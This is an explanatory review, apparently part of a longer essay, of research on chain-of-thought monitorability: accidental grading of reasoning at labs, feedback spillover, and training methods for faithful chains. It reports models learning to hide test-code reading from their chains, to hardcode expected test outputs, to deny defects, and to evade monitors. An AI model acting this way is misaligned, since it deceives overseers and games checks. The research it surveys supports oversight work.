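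Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had already raised this concern in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of those companies later found that they had graded private chains by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the chain to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The error went unnoticed for some time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer's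 graphical interface.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents of this kind. A separate error exposed chains of thought to graders in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, most of them near the end of training. Graders also saw the chains of thought of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

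Redwood Research estimates that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew to look for it. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, 100 random inputs have a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, the chance is under 1%, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 inputs. A program could check many more inputs than a person by changing only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and seeing whether the reward changes.

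Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading chains of thought, so the error only slightly weakened its argument that the model was safe to release. Redwood Research was more worried about what the repeated mistakes implied for later models, where a similar one could invalidate a more important safety test. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' chains of thought out of the reward.

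OpenAI turned out to have made the same kind of mistake. It built a system that automatically detects graded chains, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had read the chains in some runs for its released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It gave a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026).

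OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the chain and had slightly different prompts, so access to the chain had no easily measurable effect on the rewards. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected.

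In further experiments, OpenAI graded chains of thought and checked whether this changed properties such as how confident they sounded. It found no substantial changes, even though all but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any affected model.

### What OpenAI's tests could not detect

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The tests rule out a large and general effect, which had been a real possibility. They provide much less evidence about rare statements in the chain, which may be the ones that matter most.

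The review describes a scenario that fits all of OpenAI's published results. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scores, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. By the end of training, the model has learned to leave such goals out of its chain of thought, which is otherwise unchanged. The comparison of graders would not detect such a rare difference, and the monitorability score would stay the same because it measures other things.

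In this scenario the grader penalises 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives the product as 150 in a million, which is ten times too high.) Even a rate this low can matter, because a consistent bias doesn't cancel out as random errors do.

A second scenario involves a grader that mostly ignores the chain but lets it change the score now and then. Two graders without access to the chain might disagree 3% of the time simply because their prompts differ. Against that background, OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a grader whose score depended on the chain in 1% of cases. The review guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the chain could have influenced the rewards for up to

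0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion tokens.

The reviewer thinks this is plausibly more training than in almost any published study of how quickly grading damages chains of thought. The comparison assumes that a weak influence on many episodes has the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. In theory, this should hold for small updates, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it, but nobody outside the companies seems to have tested it at this scale. For the power-seeking scenario, the same guess gives 150 million tokens.

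OpenAI's experiments with deliberately graded chains of thought provide good evidence about the properties they measured. But a rare admission might respond to training at a very different rate from a model's tone of confidence, which appears in every chain. Redwood Research therefore asked for new experiments on rare admissions. It also asked OpenAI to publish the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without the chain, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would directly measure how much of the training signal came from the chain.

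Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 3% that the grading had taught the models to hide misaligned goals or similar things. Even if it had, the models' chains of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action while they were carrying it out. But the developers would have lost the chance to see signs of the model's goals before it acted, and they might wrongly conclude that those goals were fine.

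How reassuring the investigation is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but some claims still relied on evidence it did not share. Readers who assume that the missing evidence is favourable will find the conclusion very reasonable, but the reviewer considered the post "absolutely not convincing" for someone who suspects OpenAI of choosing what to report.

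### Grading only the output can also change the chain

The obvious remedy is to hide the chain of thought from every grader. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) tested whether this is enough by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward for solving puzzles and a penalty that depended only on the final output.

In one puzzle, the model worked out which objects would set off a detector, then gave its answer with a short explanation. Training penalized the model whenever the explanation contained the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the model's chain of thought, and in some runs disappeared from it, although the reward did not depend on the chain of thought.

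In another experiment, the model had to submit the size of the largest island on a grid to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer so that a correct submission always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer in the program's code or change the code. GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's explanations without access to its commands or chain of thought, and penalised those that mentioned reading the code. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its chain of thought that it had read the code. Later, its chain of thought worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the code. In some outputs, the model claimed it couldn't see the code in the same turn that it read it.

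The researchers call this effect feedback spillover and propose two causes. The same parameters produce the chain and the output, so a habit learned for one can carry over to the other. The output also depends on the chain that precedes it. Suppose that explanations mention the code 60% of the time after a chain that mentions it, and 10% of the time after a chain that doesn't. If a mention in the explanation lowers the reward by 0.5, chains that don't mention the code receive 0.25 more reward on average, and training makes them more common even though nobody has read them.

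The update rule shows the second cause at work. For one attempt, with r_task as the reward for solving the puzzle and r_output as the penalty, the parameters change in proportion to

(r_task + r_output)(g_chain + g_output),

where g_chain is the direction that makes the chain more likely and g_output the direction that makes the output more likely given the chain. The penalty multiplies both directions. In the discussion below the note, one of the researchers proposes to remove it from the first:

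r_task · g_chain + (r_task + r_output) · g_output.

The chain then learns only from success at the task. The chain and the output still share parameters, so the researcher suggests also using two separate models, one for each. The team tried separate models on the detector puzzle without the changed update. The word sometimes stayed in the chain, but the results varied widely between runs.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. A model with 4 billion parameters may barely distinguish its chain from its output, and readers of the note suggested that larger models would show less spillover. The cheating required little reasoning, so the model could easily leave it out of the chain. When the penalty applied to the phrase "ground truth", the model usually wrote "answer" instead, which would be unlikely to confuse a monitor. The judge's penalty lowered the share of puzzles passed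 from 93.8% to 82.6%. A run four times as long raised it to 87%, and its chains mentioned the code even less.

Spillover may still matter in large models. In Redwood Research's piece on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into their chains of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect rewarded good-looking chains, and doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause. The models don't separate thinking from output very strictly and sometimes think in the output, where graders can see it.

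In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) reaches a related conclusion by analysing incentives. Suppose breaking a safety rule gains an agent g in reward, and a monitor catches the violation with probability p and imposes a penalty c. Breaking the rule then increases expected reward whenever g is greater than pc. A model trained under these conditions gets more reward if it treats the rule as an obstacle, and reasoning that excuses the violation helps it do so. Training can therefore reinforce the excuses even if no grader reads them. Further training can also teach the model to evade the monitor, which lowers p and so increases the range of violations that raise expected reward.

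### Habits passed on through training data

Fine-tuning can also affect chains without any grader. Developers sometimes fine-tune new models on text from earlier ones, as the first stage of the procedure does with generated reasoning. A student that imitates chains which leave out certain thoughts may learn to omit them too, even if the developers have since fixed the mistake that caused the omissions. A reader of Redwood Research's review added that this could happen even if the teacher wasn't hard to monitor, because tidy chains might be enough to teach a model that its thoughts should look tidy.

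METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that fine-tuning can give a model more control over its chain of thought. Reasoning models had been poor at following instructions about the chain itself, such as ending it with a certain phrase. After METR fine-tuned open models on chains that followed such instructions, the models also followed a different set of instructions about the chain more often. A model with this ability could in principle keep a revealing phrase out of its chain, although METR's tests explicitly asked for the changes.

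For these reasons, Redwood Research considers it a mistake for companies and their critics to focus too much on preventing the grading of chains of thought. Its reviewer thinks spillover and inherited habits may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the three effects side by side in a large model.

### When the two rewards do not conflict

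A ban may also be broader than necessary. In the example with the rewritten tests, the damage comes from a conflict between two rewards. The task rewards cheating and the critic punishes admitting it, so the model does best by cheating silently. If the developers lock the tests so that cheating always fails, honest attempts still earn 0.4 on average, silent cheating earns 0 and open cheating earns −0.8. Training with the same critic then favours honest work over both kinds of cheating.

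On this view, a developer can safely reward a chain for using plain English or checking its arithmetic, as long as the task gives the model no reason to do the opposite. Some rewards on the chain can even make it more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that rewarding chains for carrying information about the model's output made several models easier to monitor.

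The argument is sound, and it explains why grading did harm in Google's run, where hacking was rewarded. But it only helps a developer who knows that the rewards don't conflict, which depends on whether the task has loopholes the developer hasn't found. Telling a critic to mark down dishonest reasoning is dangerous unless the tests are secure. Reading the private reasoning is one of the best ways to find out whether they are, so grading it is riskiest when developers most need to read it. Rewards for format or language seem much safer than rewards for the absence of bad intentions.

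### Why chains may become harder to monitor anyway

A developer who avoids all of this can still end up with a model whose chain of thought reveals little. Redwood Research's piece on Anthropic distinguishes a model's tendency to write its thoughts down from its need to do so. Grading mainly changes the tendency. If a task is too hard for the model without written steps, it has to write them somewhere and can hide them only by disguising them. That protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing.

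OpenAI studied both in November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models solve problems without a chain and how well they can control what their chains look like. They found that the first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls before it learns to reason. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

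exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)),

so a model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lowering it is the main goal of a language model's initial training. Some changes to model architecture also improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain, which agrees with what METR found in open models.

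Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to solve problems silently or to disguise a chain of thought is not the same as being hard to monitor. A model may have either ability and not use it. They nevertheless conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for a link between perplexity and monitorability, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. If the link holds, the problem comes from progress that every developer is aiming for, and no rule about graders would remove it.

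The outlook had been better in March 2026, when OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that the models had little control over their chains of thought. According to Cheng, however, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist.

By September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and an author of both the 2025 position paper and the November study, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*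 (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

It is still worth keeping graders away from private chains, because checking for exposed chains takes little effort and Google's run suggests that grading them can do damage quickly when cheating is rewarded. But a chain that no critic has graded may still leave out what produced the answer, so developers also need to test whether the answer depends on the chain.

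## Rewards that test whether the answer depends on the chain

Chains A and D in the lease example have the same words, so no critic can tell them apart by reading. A researcher can alter the chain or swap it for another, then distinguish the two cases by measuring how much the answer changes.

Reading a chain is a poor substitute for testing whether the answer depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual steps influenced a model's answer, then tested whether the influential steps could be identified from the text alone. This worked reasonably well for responses with wrong answers, but hardly at all for responses with right ones.

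Several groups have turned such experiments into training signals. *CRoS* (2026), for example, uses scrambled chains. Unlike Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, editing the chain doesn't require developers to know in advance what might have swayed the model.

### Replacing one step at a time

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) score each step of a chain by how much the answer's log-probability falls when they replace that step:

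sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here q is the question, r the original chain, a the original answer, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the chain with step i replaced. The replacement comes from a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums. A search finds the group of facts closest in subject to the step, then picks the fact in that group least similar to the step. The model rewrites that fact in the step's style, then writes a new continuation from there. A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score of 3 means it made the original answer about 20 times less likely.

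Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.95 after chain A, and this drops to 0.35 when an irrelevant fact replaces the 60-day rule. The step's score is ln(0.95/0.35), or about 1. In the run that produced chain D, the hint is still in the prompt, so "no" stays at 0.95 after the same replacement and the score is 0. The same sentence gets two different scores because the formula measures how the model behaves given the prompt in each run, not the quality of the text.

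Swaroop and colleagues use the scores to choose and weight examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They keep altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model has usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and above it, the text is usually incoherent. The loss covers only the text after the replaced step, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. To protect accuracy, the researchers also append the right answer to the higher-scoring chains. This conflicts with the main aim because it teaches the model to answer correctly after a chain that has gone wrong.

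They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with versions fine-tuned on answers alone. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average score per step was 1.33, compared with 0.58 for the answer-only version. On StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, the scores were 0.45 and 0.09. The answers also depended more on the chains when measured by cutting a chain short instead of altering it, a test the training did not use.

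Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B solved 41% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 50% for its answer-only version. When they gave right answers no weight in training, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on GSM8K rose to 3.14 and its accuracy dropped to 39%, from 87% with the usual weight.

### An earlier method: altered chains with altered answers

Training on altered chains is older than LIFT. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They kept a question fixed and gave the model a chain written for a slightly different question. For example, a model asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan would get a chain about Poseidon and Neptune, who are similar. If the model relies on its chain, its answer should change.

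GPT-4, then the strongest of the twelve models tested, changed its answer only 30% of the time when the reasoning steps were altered. On mathematics problems, it often treated the altered steps as mistakes and continued with correct ones.

Their training system, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write chains through DPO, with correct chains as the preferred examples and altered or irrelevant ones as the rejected examples. DPO therefore teaches the first model what to write, and the dependence comes from the second model, which reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. Its training includes the loss

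−log P(y′ | x, r′),

where x is the question, r′ an altered chain and y′ the answer that the altered chain leads to. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks exactly this kind of example. A third loss penalises the model if the correct answer doesn't score clearly higher after the correct chain than after an altered one.

When a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FRODO was given an altered chain on StrategyQA, its accuracy fell by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on chains. A larger drop is better here because it means the answer followed the chain. When FRODO was trained without the loss on altered answers, the drop was 34.6 points. On a second set of questions, the gain was only 2 points. FRODO was also more accurate on unaltered questions than the models it was compared with.

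### Blocking the shortcut during the update

A training method can also leave the reward alone and change which parts of the model's computation the update reinforces. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from three conditions on a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A:

- The chain is sufficient if someone could predict the answer from it, so that the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
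- The chain is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the chain is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.
- The chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer.

Chain D is sufficient because its last line reveals the answer, but it isn't necessary. It also isn't complete, because changing the hint from "no" to "yes" while keeping the chain fixed would change the answer.

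The researchers tried four changes to the GRPO update. The most consistent, CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the chain contribute to parameter updates. Generation and rewards stay the same, but the update can no longer directly strengthen a route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain.

They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

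In a second experiment, models of 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and could see some of the tests. They learned to store the expected outputs in a table, so nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but the smaller model's programs passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary GRPO, the chain described generic debugging and almost never revealed the table. After training with CoT Gradient, the chain usually revealed the table, but the cheating did not decrease.

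The third experiment is the best evidence that the effect generalises. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without any hints, and added wrong hints only afterwards. The CoT Gradient version followed these hints about as often as the ordinary version. But when it did, the hint showed at least implicitly in about 90% of its chains, while the ordinary version's chains became less revealing as training went on. The method is therefore of little use for making models resist bad hints, but very useful for seeing when a hint has worked.

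### Rewarding a chain for predicting its own output

A reward for dependence can also come from comparing chains that a model has already written. TraceLift tests whether a chain helps a second model, while the mutual-information reward measures how much a chain helps the model that wrote it predict its own output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) introduced this reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* as an addition to the usual task reward. Bakker and Anwar later used it without any task reward, in a separate stage that makes finished models easier to monitor.

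GRPO already samples several chains for each prompt. For a prompt x with chains z₁ to zₙ and outputs o₁ to oₙ, the reward for the i-th attempt is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own chain. The second is the log of the output's average probability after all the chains sampled for that prompt, including its own. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the number of tokens in the output, keeps the policy from increasing its reward by writing longer outputs. The calculation is short with two chains and a one-token output.

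| Probability after its own chain | Probability after the other chain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.8) = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 |

In the first row, the chain affects the output. In the second, the output is equally likely whichever chain comes before it. In the third, the model produced an output that its own chain made unlikely, as in chain C, where the dates support "no" but the answer is "yes".

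Unlike the penalty in the previous section, this reward encourages the policy to admit cheating. Stating a plan in the chain to copy the expected outputs into the program makes such a program much more likely, so the statement earns a reward. No monitor is involved in training, so the policy also gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses.

The comparison works only if the chains in a group differ. If one chain in chain A's group misreads the lease as requiring 30 days and leads to "yes", chain A gets credit for leading to "no". But if every chain in the group counts to 9 July, "no" is equally likely after all of them, so they all score 0 even though each answer follows from its chain. Long outputs such as programs give the chains more ways to differ. Every chain in chain D's group also scores 0, because the hint fixes the answer whatever the chain says. A chain that mentioned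 the hint would score 0 too, so the reward can't teach the model to mention it in this case.

### Making private codes expensive

A model could earn this reward without becoming any easier to understand. It might learn to begin a chain with "Well" before answering "no" and with "So" before answering "yes". The chain would then predict the answer perfectly, but only for a reader who knew the code.

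To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar limit how far the model's outputs after a given chain may move from what the original model would have written after the same chain. They measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence, which for new probabilities p and original probabilities q is

Σ p²/q − 1.

Suppose the original model answered "yes" and "no" equally often after a chain that opened with "Well" and said nothing else of substance. If the new model answers "no" 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.99²/0.5 + 0.01²/0.5 − 1, or 0.96. The researchers allowed an average of 0.4 in their coding test, so a code like this would quickly use up the allowance. Writing chain A more often does not increase the divergence, because the original model already answers "no" after it.

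The constraint discourages new codes, but it doesn't remove any code that the original model already had. It also lets the model write different chains and so behave differently. Training can therefore make a model easier to monitor through what the researchers call revelation, where the model starts to disclose what it was already doing, or replacement, where it switches to doing something else that its chains describe more openly.

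The reward changes only the chain and the constraint changes only the output, so the two don't conflict over the same tokens. The researchers also cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so that training acts mostly on the chains that reveal least.

### How much monitorability came back

The first test used a version of GPT-OSS-120B whose chains had become shorter and harder to monitor. GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model used as a judge, rated each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the output and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% of the lost monitorability on a broad test of academic knowledge and 23.6% on competition mathematics.

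These percentages describe a small change. The judge's average score on the science questions had fallen only from 3.79 to 3.48, so recovering 56.3% of the loss means gaining about 0.18 points. The paper's appendix gives the retrained model a score of 3.47, slightly below the 3.48 it started from. In that table, retrained versions of the original, unshortened model also score below 3.79, so the judge may have scored the two sets under different conditions. Still, the mismatch makes the recovery figures less certain.

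The coding test gives stronger evidence because hidden tests, rather than a language model, determined which programs had cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that usually passed the tests it could see and failed the hidden ones, and its chains concealed this. A monitor tried to detect the cheating from the chains alone.

| | Before | Reward alone | Reward with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
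| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating detected | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised false alarms on a fifth of the other programs, and most programs were wrong. With the constraint, detection rose from 1.4% to 37.4% and false alarms stayed rare. The number of programs that cheated undetected fell from about 85 in every 100 before the training to about 17 afterwards. Most of this improvement came from less cheating, since the number would have fallen to 26 even if the monitor had not improved.

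The drop in cheating is surprising because nothing in the reward favoured correct programs. To explain it, the researchers swapped chains between the old and new models. The old model's programs were correct 12.0% of the time when it wrote them after its own chains and 47.6% of the time when it wrote them after the new model's chains, close to the new model's own 48.2%. The new model had learned to write chains that led even the old model to honest solutions, so training had replaced the cheating rather than made the chains reveal it.

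The swap also shows that the old model's programs depended heavily on its chains, even though the monitor could find almost no cheating in them. An answer can depend on a chain that doesn't reveal what matters. Anwar and colleagues had proved a general version of this point. If Y is the fact that a monitor wants to know, such as whether a program cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

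The reward estimates the left-hand side, which is the information that the chain Z gives about the output O beyond what the prompt X gives. Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. A chain that listed the program's variable names, for example, would raise the second term without revealing any cheating. A monitor can gain from the chain only if the chain contains some information about the output, but that information doesn't guarantee a gain. Anwar and colleagues also worried that chains might earn a high reward by simply writing out the answer in advance, but they did not see this happen.

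Bakker and Anwar had similar results with a customer-support model that denied known product defects. The denial rate fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before training. The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately made hard to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from a partial chain whether the response would be safe. The training did not noticeably improve the model's ability to follow instructions about how its chain should look; such an improvement would have been a warning sign.

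Their most direct test of dependence gave weaker results. They looked for passages in a chain that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. Among GPT-OSS-120B's chains on the science questions, the share with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5% for the original model and from 37.4% to 41.9% for the shortened one. Both differences are well within the margin of error, and the chains also became longer, which made them more likely to contain such a passage. The evidence that the reward makes chains easier to monitor is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes answers depend on them more.

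The two properties can even move in opposite directions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that models whose chains were easier to monitor often attended less to the chain while writing the answer. Attention only roughly indicates influence, but the finding is a reason to measure the two properties separately.

### Dependence rewards can be gamed too

A policy can exploit a measure of dependence just as it can exploit a critic. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model for how sensitive its answer was to small changes in the numbers that represent the chain's tokens. The first version of the reward favoured long text, and a 4-billion-parameter model lengthened its outputs until they reached the 2,048-token limit. The researchers then shuffled the tokens to destroy their meaning, measured the sensitivity that remained,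 and removed it from the reward. Outputs then stayed well below the limit.

*Why2Speak* (2026) uses a simpler reward for a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation:

R = 1(decision correct) × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 otherwise. A correct decision that depends on the full chain earns 1.3, and any other correct decision earns 1. On a yes-or-no choice, this means that the bonus goes only to a model that would have decided wrongly without its full reasoning. That is a sensible way to find questions where the chain matters. But a policy could also collect the bonus by getting worse at quick decisions, and the formula can't distinguish this from better use of the chain.

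### When a model is right to ignore its chain

An answer that doesn't change when the chain is edited may be a sign of good judgement. In LIFT's own example, the question explains that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre events without dancing, then asks whether playing it at a funeral would be unusual. The untrained model wrote four sensible steps and answered yes, and replacing any of them left the answer's probability unchanged. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had already settled on its answer. That is probably true, but the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

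After training, each step scored about 3, so one irrelevant fact in the chain made the right answer about 20 times less likely. Someone who wants to learn from the chain might welcome this, but someone who relies on the answer would prefer the model that such a fact couldn't mislead. FRODO carries a stronger form of this risk, because its training rewards the second model for following a chain that contradicts the question. In the lease example, it would teach the model to answer "yes" after a chain that states 30 days, even though the question states the 60-day rule.

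Measures of dependence can therefore make a competent model look unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues criticised one that counts how often a model's answer stays the same without a chain. In its raw form, this measure had almost no relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025). It tracked accuracy only after they divided it by how often the model chose the same letter when they shuffled the options. Taken literally, the corrected measure implies that a model's chains become less faithful whenever the model gets better at a task.

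Jia and colleagues had a related problem, in that two ways of assessing chains disagreed. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. But hiding the chain from the model changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, which would make its chains look less necessary. Measures based on gradients, meaning how strongly small changes in the chain affect the answer, ranked the two models in the same order as the judgements. Jia and colleagues used those measures instead, although choosing a measure because it agrees with language models' judgements ties it to what those models count as a faithful chain.

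The mutual-information reward is less exposed to these problems because it compares chains that the model wrote itself and never inserts a false step. On an easy question, its rewards are all close to zero, so it changes the model little. A reasonable precaution for methods that edit chains would be to apply them only to questions that the model gets wrong without a chain.

Even a well-chosen edit gives only indirect evidence. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that all existing measures of faithfulness observe behaviour and none checks the internal computation. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend human review or a separate test in safety-critical uses.

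### Depending on a rule that doesn't exist

An answer can depend on a chain that contains false claims. If the model actually used the invented 90-day rule in chain B, removing that rule would disturb the answer as much as removing the real one would in chain A. Both chains could earn 1.3 under the *Why2Speak* reward. The table compares the methods on the four properties of a good chain.

| Method | Correct | Consistent | Grounded | Faithful |
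|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing steps (LIFT) | Yes, through appended answers | No | No | Partly, step by step |
| Altered chains with altered answers (FRODO) | Yes | Partly, answer follows chain | No | Partly, whole chain |
| Updating through the chain (CoT Gradient) | Yes, through the usual reward | No | No | Partly, by weakening the shortcut |
| Mutual-information reward | No | Partly, answer fits chain | No | Partly, by comparing chains |
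| Bonus if cutting the chain changes the decision | Yes | No | No | Partly, whole chain |

None of them measures groundedness, because none compares the chain with the lease. Training for all four properties therefore needs both a critic that has the lease, which can distinguish chain A from chain B, and a test of dependence, which can distinguish chain A from chain D.

Combining a critic with a test of dependence is awkward when the chain is private and the critic sees only a separate explanation. A model that writes its explanation after its answer can't have used that explanation to reach the answer, so the test has to use the private chain. The critic would then approve the facts in the explanation while the answer came from the chain, and the developers would still need to check that the two texts agree.
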